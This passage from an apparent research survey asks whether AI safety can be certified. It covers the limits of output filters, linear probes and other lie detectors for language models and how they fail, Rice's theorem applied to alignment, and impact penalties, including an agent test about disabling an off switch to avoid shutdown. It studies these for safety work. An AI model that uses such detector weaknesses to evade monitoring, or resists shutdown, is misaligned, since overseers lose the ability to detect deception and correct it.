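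Young also proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. But a rule that classifies every action as harmful scores 0, because its verdict never varies and so provides no information, even though the rule would block every harmful action along with every useful one.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem about text: a rule that judges content from strings alone must allow every string or none, because content survives re-encoding. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the recipient might be able to decode any re-encoding, and that the filter has no information about which. Real recipients are more limited, so the theorem doesn't show that every real filter is useless.

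### Adding the context to the state

One reply to the argument from identical systems is to count the context as part of the system. If the second firm's agent had a current list of trusted recipients, the two agents would be in different states.

Experiments by Zhang and Jiang suggest that context helps but is hard to use. Their safety system, which combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment, caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a test of general criminal harm, but only 4 of 27 tasks in which an attacker turned an agent against its owner. In some of those tasks, a payment looked legitimate because the system had no information about whom the user had asked the agent to pay. Adding the user's goal to the system's information was not enough without a structured way to compare the goal with the action. The rules were partly at fault, since a general-purpose language model without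 them caught about 60 percent of the cases in both tests.

A list can specify trusted recipients, though somebody has to keep it current. Specifying deception or weapons assistance requires much more, because the state would have to include what people believe, know and intend. A proof by invariants would also need rules for how those beliefs and intentions change, and nobody has rules reliable enough for that.

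Barrier certificates suggest a partial way around this problem, because they allow for unknown disturbances within stated limits. A certificate for an AI system could likewise allow for any user whose knowledge stays within some limit. The guarantee would hold only for such users, and a developer can't easily check what the users of a public chatbot know.

### Looking for deception inside the system

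The premise that identical systems can differ in harm is least convincing for deception, if an attempt to deceive is enough to count as harmful. If such attempts leave a consistent trace inside a network, a certificate might be able to use it.

Researchers often look for the trace with a *linear probe*. A language model produces thousands of internal numbers, its *activations*, as it writes each word. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates deception.

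Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential probe of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the same factual sentences under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. They tested it on more realistic cases, such as the insider-trading simulation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC scores above 0.96 for this probe. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive.

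Some of the best evidence for an internal trace comes from lies that are worded exactly like honest answers. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model replied, "I do not know the answer." Sometimes this was true, and sometimes the model had shown elsewhere that it knew. They built a detector by comparing a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the detector separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793, while 97.5 percent of randomly chosen formulas scored below 0.733. It also worked on a Mistral model and, narrowly, on a Qwen model, but not on Google's Gemma 3, which had only 34 lies to test.

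Since the words were identical, the activations must have contained something that the text did not. That may not have been dishonesty, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. The detector may have picked up a difference between the questions instead.

Probes do much worse on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's on ten datasets, using a smaller model. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and was 0.374 on a dataset in which the model contradicts facts it has learned. Yet probes trained separately on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Different kinds of deception may produce different activation patterns, or the separately trained probes may have learned incidental features of each dataset. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found nearly 100 different linear formulas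 that detected deception in a single model, so there may be no single quantity to track.

Lies that come from training seem harder to detect than lies that come from instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52, almost chance, on the trained lies. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82. This comparison favors the judge, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

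A probe can also learn to detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters such as flat-earthers. One of Goldowsky-Dill's probes scored 0.862 when the false answers came with the character's instructions and the true answers came with ordinary ones, but 0.438 when both came with the character's instructions. The probe may have been detecting disobedience. In another test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test.

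This problem may be fixable. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters and a perfect 1 on the test with brackets. However, they designed its training to remove this particular confusion, and they expect others remain.

A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of cases when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. The threshold is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill's group had reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.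 Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent. A detector like this could be very useful to people monitoring an AI system, but a certificate has to cover every case.

### Deciding which answers are lies

All of these scores depend on labeling which answers were deceptive, and that already requires knowing what a model believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice could be following a habit, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

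In an experiment from the same work, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, it was making a mistake rather than lying. In more far-fetched scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its role once the researchers said it could stop.

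Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. However, they found a way to check for a belief indirectly, such as by asking a model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender. Across various indirect tests, the better of their two base models acted on its trained belief about the user's gender 78 percent of the time.

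Labels are unreliable in practice too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples. About a quarter of the labels changed when another AI model reviewed them with fuller information. They trained whole models, rather than probes, to detect lies. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Wrong labels may partly explain the drop.

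Some deception involves no lie. *aletheia retrospective*, an account by the research group EleutherAI of a lie-detection contest it took part in, notes that an AI agent on a long task could mislead people by leaving things out of its report. Researchers would find this hard to label because there is no false statement to compare with the model's beliefs.

Deception may also leave no trace inside the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* imagines a program that looks up a stored answer to each question. Some of the answers could look like calculated deception, but nothing in the table would mark them as such. Real language models don't work this way, but the example shows that deceptive behavior doesn't guarantee a common internal pattern.

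Even a perfect detector of attempts would not settle whether anyone had been deceived, since that also depends on the listener.

### What a certificate can still rule out

The argument from identical systems shows that the system alone doesn't determine what is harmful. But a certificate only needs an invariant that separates harmful states from those the system can reach, not a function that equals harm.

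Let W be the set of all system states that would be harmful in at least one context. Whether a state belongs to W does not depend on the context the system is in. If a certificate shows that the system never enters W, then the system does no harm in any of the contexts considered. A rule that keeps the system out of W is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it forbids everything harmful and some harmless things too. In the email example, a rule against sending files outside the firm would protect the second firm, but the first firm would have to send its accountant the price list by hand.

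How much output a safe rule must forbid depends on how many contexts it has to cover. If any string could be harmful to some recipient who knows how to decode it, the only safe rule forbids all output. Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation. A rule that has to cover only recipients who read ordinary languages may forbid far fewer strings, but its guarantee doesn't extend to other recipients.

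Harm from inaction is a harder problem. An agent that never sends email could harm a firm that is waiting for an urgent warning. If sending a message is harmful in one context and not sending it is harmful in another, then W contains both options and the agent cannot avoid W. This kind of certificate therefore has to be limited to harms that the system causes by acting, such as leaking a file.

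## Undecidable properties and proofs that err on the safe side

A certificate can allow for unknown contexts by requiring the system to avoid every output that would be harmful in any of them. Someone still has to prove that the system never produces such an output. A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 implies that no single procedure can settle this for every program.

### Rice's theorem

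An *extensional property* of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input. "Never prints the password" is extensional, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because a long program and a short one can give the same output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given extensional property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

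The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell which. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. The algorithm would then be wrong about that program.

Now suppose that an algorithm could decide whether any program ever prints the password. It would also solve the halting problem:

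1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program T that first runs M on w, without displaying anything, and then prints the password.
3. If M halts on w, T goes on to print the password. If M runs forever, T never gets that far.
4. Ask the algorithm whether T ever prints the password. Its answer reveals whether M halts.

Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no algorithm can answer the question about passwords for every program. The same construction works for any extensional property that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, there is a program Q such that exactly one of Q and a program that runs forever in silence has the property. If T is built to run M on w and then behave exactly like Q, T matches Q if M halts and the silent program if it doesn't.

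Violations can be easier to establish than safety. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running the program in isolation until it does. But no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. When the requirement is confidentiality, the gatekeeper can't always confirm violations either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one report stops early, the gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the program has finished or is only slow.

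### What the applications to AI assume

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI model does what its designers intend. They assume the designers already have a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can decide for every possible model whether all its outputs are acceptable.

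*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers a language model agent that writes programs for a computer to run. The paper starts with one dangerous program and counts every program with the same input-output behavior as dangerous. No algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will ever run one of these programs. An agent may wait for one tool to finish before it uses the next, so predicting its actions can require solving the halting problem for its tools.

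Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and running time. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that deployed language models don't meet this condition because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The relevant result for them is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

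Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls the properties that matter for alignment "precisely semantic," because safety is about what a system does rather than its source code. In computability theory, "semantic" means extensional, or dependent only on a program's input-output behavior, whereas in everyday use it refers to meaning. What an output means or does to people also depends on people, purposes or circumstances outside the system, which makes harm a *contextual property*.

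In the example of the two firms, identical AI agents email a price list to an accountant. The agents share every extensional property, but only the firm that dismissed her is harmed. Harm is therefore not an extensional property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly.

The two problems also need different remedies. More computing time or a simpler program may help establish whether the agent will ever send the price list. Neither would show whether the accountant still works for the firm, but a current staff list would.

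Rice's theorem becomes relevant to harm once someone replaces harm with a fixed set of forbidden outputs. Melo and colleagues do this with their judge function, and Franco and Gershenson do it by taking a dangerous program as given. Franco and Gershenson say they don't define danger itself. Alice might consider a program safe if it damages Bob but spares her, and both might overlook the harm it does to Eve. Someone therefore has to decide first what counts as harm in a given context. If they do so by choosing a set of forbidden outputs, they still have to prove that a program never produces them.

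Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that even some properties of the machine alone fall outside Rice's theorem. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is contained. Fox replies that containment depends partly on how a machine computes. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where somebody could read it, then erase it and print harmless text. Another machine could print the same text without storing the secret. Speed can matter too, since an autonomous bus with less than a second to avoid a crash needs the right answer in time.

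Fox's argument shows that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, but it doesn't show that containment is decidable. Fox also proves that some non-extensional properties are undecidable. Containment is probably one of them, because the halting argument works without Rice's theorem. A program that runs M and then prints a secret is contained only if M never halts, provided that running M doesn't leak anything.

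### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but as Fox stresses, it doesn't rule out establishing the answer for a particular program. For example, we can see without a general algorithm that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print the password. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise accepts that restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, but doubts that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

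Some very short programs are hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks each even number from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but this doesn't show that the program will never open the safe. Such cases seem to be unusual. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came mainly from programs built to cause it. But random programs may be a poor guide to the programs a capable AI would write.

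Limits on memory and running time make safety decidable in principle. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must repeat a state and loop. A checker can therefore run it until it stops or repeats a state. Similarly, Melo and colleagues note that one could test a network on all 2^L possible L-bit inputs. But a 100-bit input, about a dozen characters, has roughly 10³⁰ possible values, and checking them all at a billion tests per second would take about 40 trillion years.

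Pérez-Acle proves that even a clever checker, if it is always right about what programs do within a time limit, must take about as long on some programs as running them for the full time. Franco and Gershenson add that limiting the agent isn't enough if "dangerous" still means behaving like a given program on every possible input, so the definition of danger needs limits too.

Agarwal describes a trilemma in which a verifier can be any two of *sound* (it certifies no misaligned system), *complete* (it certifies every aligned one) and fast, but not all three. Part of the argument is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those two values,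 so tests elsewhere can't distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one.

But a verifier that could read the system's code would look up the threshold. This part of the argument therefore limits testing, not proofs such as the one for repeated squaring.

### Building systems that comply

Designers can also restrict which programs they allow. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components that provably comply and combining them only by operations that preserve compliance. For example, one layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, and stacking a finite number of layers preserves this property. Running the network repeatedly as an agent can remove the guarantee, but a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps restores it.

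Guaranteeing that a system always finishes is much easier than guaranteeing that it is aligned, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that finishing doesn't imply alignment. For alignment, they suggest passing each output to the judge function and replacing any it rejects with one it accepts. This works by construction, but only if the judge function exists and runs quickly enough. They consider defining that function the main practical difficulty.

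Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite machine doesn't cover whatever the machine may become by modifying itself, and that no algorithm can verify a property across all finite machines. This is a good argument against allowing arbitrary self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita goes further, concluding that lasting certification is possible only for systems that eventually stop changing what they compute.

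That conclusion is too strong, because an invariant can hold through an endless series of changes if every permitted change preserves it. Suppose a program prints 0, and each night it rewrites itself to print a number one higher. It never stops changing, but it will never print a negative number, because each rewrite keeps the number at zero or above. This would be true even if the same rewriting rule ruined other programs, as Gumbau Mezquita's theorem assumes.

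### Rejecting some programs that would never fail

Programmers already use guarantees that are sound and fast but not complete. Consider this program:

```
x = 5
if 2 + 2 == 5:
    x = "five"
print(x + 1)
```

The program never fails. Its third line never runs, so x stays 5 and the program prints 6. A simple type checker, a tool that examines programs before they run, would reject it anyway. The checker allows each variable to hold only one type of value, such as numbers or text, and this program contains an instruction that would put text in x. The checker doesn't check whether that instruction will ever run.

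In return, no program that the checker accepts will ever try to add a number to text. The proof uses the invariant that every variable holds a value of its own type. Each permitted step preserves this invariant, and the checker allows addition only between variables and values of the number type. Trying to add a number to text would violate the invariant, so an accepted program can never do it. The separation condition holds even though the invariant also excludes harmless programs.

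A better checker could recognize that 2 + 2 is not 5. But the condition could instead be that some other program halts, so no checker can accept exactly the programs that never fail. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound method of certifying safety fails to certify infinitely many safe programs. One of them searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound method can't certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but has no certificate.

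*Abstract interpretation*, a standard method for analyzing programs, trades precision for speed in the same way. For example, an analyzer may record only that x lies between 0 and 10. If it then computes x − x without tracking that both numbers are the same, it gets a range of −10 to 10. It would therefore warn that dividing by x − x + 1 might mean dividing by zero, although the divisor is always 1.

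How much an over-approximation would limit an AI system's usefulness depends on what people need the system to do. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper can do its job without classifying every program correctly, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. A company whose agent only reads sales figures and writes reports might manage with a short list, even if the list leaves out many other safe programs. A general-purpose assistant would be harder to accommodate.

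### Harm that no efficient check can recognize

Checking a finished output avoids the halting problem, because the text already exists, but the check can still require too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are notions of harm that no efficient check of outputs can recognize. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that certain problems take a long time to solve by any method.

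More exactly, for any language model whose outputs are harmless, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful under some notion of harm. No efficient filter can distinguish the two models' outputs, even if it runs for longer than the models do. A filter that erred on the safe side by blocking 99 percent of the second model's harmful outputs would therefore also block about 99 percent of the first model's harmless ones.

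Ball and colleagues constructed the second model and its notion of harm for the proof. They treat harm as a function of the output text, so the result doesn't depend on who reads the text or why. The result also doesn't show that a filter for a familiar harm, such as printing a particular customer's address, must fail. They acknowledge that the model in a related theorem about filtering prompts may be contrived, and the theorem about outputs uses similar techniques. But they add that in cryptography, weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

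That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorem shows only that such filters fail for some models and some notions of harm, which may not include the ones people care about.

### Safety theorems that take harm as given

Safety theorems often leave the definition of harm to the designer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm as an event H that either happens or doesn't. They assume that somebody has specified H, possibly in ordinary language, and they don't choose between the definitions of Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues. They aim to bound the probability of H when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

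Suppose three equally plausible theories put the chance that an action causes harm at 1, 2 and 30 percent. The average is 11 percent, but a cautious guardrail would use 30 percent, another over-approximation, because it is at least as high as the true chance whichever theory is correct. If the guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 20 percent and the first theory is correct, it blocks an action that would almost certainly have done no harm. The actual bounds also take into account how plausible each theory is. They hold only if the true theory is among those considered, and even then only with some probability or after enough data.

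In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a harmful event H too much. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't make them much more common. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing H would take many coordinated errors, all understating the danger.

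The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover misuse, such as a person using accurate predictions to develop a weapon.

Here, too, the designer chooses H. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that humans should make, and they don't try to settle it. They also say that a definition of harm that could withstand an AI trying to exploit its flaws would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their view, H needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the predictor's training. But the theorem bounds only the harms that H includes.

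## Whether harm adds up

The danger of two outputs, two AI agents or two runs of one system is often not the sum of their separate dangers, and sometimes all of it comes from their interaction. A developer who has settled on a definition of harm therefore often can't budget it by checking each part separately and adding up the results. Engineers can do this with energy when the parts of a machine barely affect each other, because the total energy is then the sum of the separate energies. When parts do interact, as two nearby magnets do, physicists add a term for the interaction.

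### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Let S be a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone flips a fair coin to get another bit, A, and then computes B = S xor A, which is 0 if S and A are equal and 1 if they differ. Four cases are equally likely:

| S | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who has only A learns nothing about S, because A came from a coin flip. Someone who has only B learns nothing either, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. But anyone who has both can recover S by computing A xor B. In terms of mutual information, I(S; A) and I(S; B) are both 0 bits, while I(S; A, B) is 1 bit.

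Cryptographers call this *secret sharing* and use it to protect important keys, since a thief who steals one part learns nothing about the key. But a safety test that measures information about S would also pass both A and B, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because each part scores exactly zero. The method works with any number of parts, so a checker with all but one may still find nothing.

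Information can also add up to less than the sum of its parts. Two copies of S carry 1 bit each but only 1 bit together. An exact sum does exist if the checker measures each part in light of the earlier ones:

I(S; A, B) = I(S; A) + I(S; B | A).

In the example, this is 0 + 1. The last term depends on what the recipient already has, so the checker needs to know that too. With some measures of privacy loss, a developer can add up the separate limits, as long as each limit holds regardless of the earlier outputs.

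The recipient's other knowledge may concern something the system never handled. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to change a password that has only three possible values. Suppose Ann picks any of the three at random, while Ben has to pick a value different from his old one. For each new password, an onlooker then learns one value that it is not, so the onlooker knows the same amount about both. But if Ann and Ben still use their old passwords on other accounts, the onlooker has learned nothing about Ann's old password and can now guess Ben's with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither method of changing the password involves the other accounts. The paper also proves limits on such leaks that hold whatever the outside secret is, but they have to assume the worst about it.

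### Thresholds and harms that cancel

Suppose AI systems at two clinics each prescribe a patient a safe daily dose of the same painkiller. A patient who takes both may suffer liver damage, although neither dose alone would have done any harm. Because the doses add up even though the harms don't, a limit on the total dose would protect the patient, as long as both prescriptions count towards the same limit.

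Harms can also cancel. A drug that raises blood pressure and one that lowers it might each injure a patient who took it alone, but together they might leave the patient's blood pressure unchanged. A budget that added the two harms could forbid the second drug when the patient needed it to offset the first.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, build a threshold into their measure. If an event caused an outcome with utility u, and an alternative would have led to utility u′, the harm is

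max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where d is the default utility. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose a waiter receives a $30 tip where $20 is customary, and utility is measured in dollars. A payroll error that takes $6 leaves $24, which is still above the default, so the harm is zero. The same goes for a different $6 error. If both errors happen, the waiter is left with $18, and together they do $2 of harm.

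The measured harm of an action can even depend on which other actions were available. In the earlier example of two treatments for a deadly disease, treatment 1 harms nobody if it is the only treatment. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the rest. Beckers and colleagues calculate that when treatment 2 is also available, treatment 1 harms the 16 percent of patients who die but would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that this compares each action with the best possible action for each patient, which no doctor could have known in advance. If they are right, harm has to be measured against a different default, but it still isn't a fixed amount for each treatment.

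### Adding harm across people

Even when everyone agrees on how much harm each person suffers, adding these amounts can give strange results. Beckers and colleagues first point out an advantage of adding harms rather than utilities. Suppose a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up utilities favors killing him, while adding up harms favors leaving him alone if the default is that everyone's health continues on its present course. This result depends on treating the patients' deaths as part of that course, because if their default were to stay alive, each death would count as a harm of not operating.

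The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that most people consider one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if harms add up, and a death counts as 1 and a headache as one-millionth, then 5 million headaches total 5, which is more than the death. Counting each headache for less only raises the number needed to outweigh a death.

Norcross also described a circle of judgments. People judge one death to be worse than 5 million headaches, the headaches to be worse than 5 million one-in-a-million risks of death, and those risks to be worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that the judgments about risk come from two different stories. In one, people drive to buy headache medicine, a familiar risk that they tend to ignore. In the other, poisonous gas threatens a city, and people exaggerate the risk.

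Beckers and colleagues model this by replacing each probability with the weight that people give it. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of one unit of harm. The expected total is 1, the same as if one person were certain to suffer that harm. The weighted total is 0 if people treat the risk as zero, and 2 if they treat it as 1 in 500. This may explain how people react to policies, but it would make a poor safety limit, because a frightening news story could push an unchanged policy over the limit.

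Accounting for fairness can also prevent harms from adding up. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all of them belong to one disadvantaged group than if they are a random selection. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. If one policy harms every member of a listed group and another harms everyone else by the same amount, the first incurs the penalty alone, but the two together do not, because they harm everyone equally.

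### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can't be checked on a single run. A *trace* is a record of one run, and a *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if all its traces are in the set. "Never prints the password" is a trace property, because one bad run is enough to show a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a broader class of requirements. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so it can constrain all of a system's runs taken together.

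Keeping a secret is the standard example. As Finkbeiner explains in *Temporal Hyperproperties*, one can test for secrecy by comparing the outputs of runs that start with different values of the secret. Consider three programs that receive a secret bit and print one bit:

- Zero always prints 0.
- One always prints 1.
- Copy prints the secret.

Zero and One reveal nothing about the secret, while Copy reveals it. But when the secret is 0, Copy's run is identical to Zero's, and when the secret is 1, it is identical to One's. Any trace property that accepts both Zero and One must therefore accept Copy too. A stricter trace property, such as "always prints 0," is another over-approximation, because it guarantees secrecy only by rejecting One, which is harmless.

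A record of one run can't show whether a system caused harm either, because that depends on what would otherwise have happened.

### Running two copies side by side

Invariants can be used even for requirements that compare runs. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) defines a *k-safety property* as one whose violations can be shown with k finite runs. Secrecy for a program without randomness is a 2-safety property, since two runs with the same public input but different secrets reveal a leak if their outputs differ. *Property Directed Self Composition* (Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to prove such a property. *Self-composition* treats k copies of the program as one larger program, so the comparison becomes an ordinary safety property of that program.

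For example, suppose a program adds up a customer's purchases and also has access to the customer's medical record. Two copies of the program run with the same purchases but different records. The difference between their totals starts at 0 and stays there, because each purchase adds the same amount to both. The difference is therefore a conserved quantity of the pair, even though neither total is conserved. This proves that no information from the record reaches the total, for any list of purchases and any pair of records.

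The proof depends on keeping the copies in step. If one copy finished before the other started, the difference would rise to the full amount of the bill before falling back to 0. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023) points out that choosing the order of steps in advance makes the method impractical in many cases. Shemer and colleagues' algorithm instead searches for a suitable order and an invariant together.

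Randomness makes the proof even harder. If the program gives random discounts, two copies may print different bills without leaking anything. A better requirement is that for every run with one record, *some* run with the other record prints the same bill. Proving this requires finding a matching run as well as an invariant. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) presents an automated method for requirements of this form.

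Some useful requirements for AI can be checked by comparing only the system's own runs. For example, a bank could require its loan model to give the same answer when only the applicant's name changes, and it can run as many copies of the model as it needs to check. Harm is harder to check this way because the second run has to include people and the world. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) shows how to construct alternative runs of a computer system by changing its state and then following the system's rules from there. Nobody has a complete set of such rules for a patient, a family or a market, or can run a second copy of one.

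The two runs would also diverge. In the shopping example, both copies kept receiving the same purchases. But if an AI agent gives a customer different advice in the second run, the customer will ask different questions and buy different things. The proof then needs assumptions about how people respond to the agent.

### Measuring impact instead of harm

Instead of defining harm, some researchers have tried penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the general form U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, μ sets how much impact matters, and R is the measure of impact, which is the difficult part to choose.

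Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility preservation*. The designer picks some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from state s if it took action a first, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where the sum is over the auxiliary goals. The agent's adjusted reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty divided by a scale. One choice of scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

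Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for taking a shortcut that breaks a vase and 0.9 for going around. It has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces one of them to 0. The penalty is 10, which is 0.5 after dividing by the scale of 20. With λ = 0.67, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.665. Going around affects neither goal, so it is worth the full 0.9 and the robot chooses it, even though nobody told it that breaking vases is bad. In Turner and colleagues' tests in small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behavior in one task.

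Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead propose *relative reachability* in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach, on average, compared with a baseline, and ignores gains. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains, because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal.

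The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a restaurant where sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

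Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but the penalties for single steps may not add up to the size of the whole change. Turner and colleagues test an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it disables the switch immediately, the penalty is only 1, because the action is compared with waiting one step and disabling the switch then. Comparing it with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at their usual settings. One version of their agent failed the test because the penalty was so low. They suggest simulating the effects of each action several steps ahead.

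Penalties don't simply add up across agents either. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf may leave enough room for people to pass, but two block the way. Suppose blocking the corridor has a penalty of 10. Each robot would get 0 if it were alone, so adding these separate penalties gives 0. If each robot's penalty is instead how much of the 10 it could have prevented by carrying a smaller load, each gets 10 and the sum is 20.

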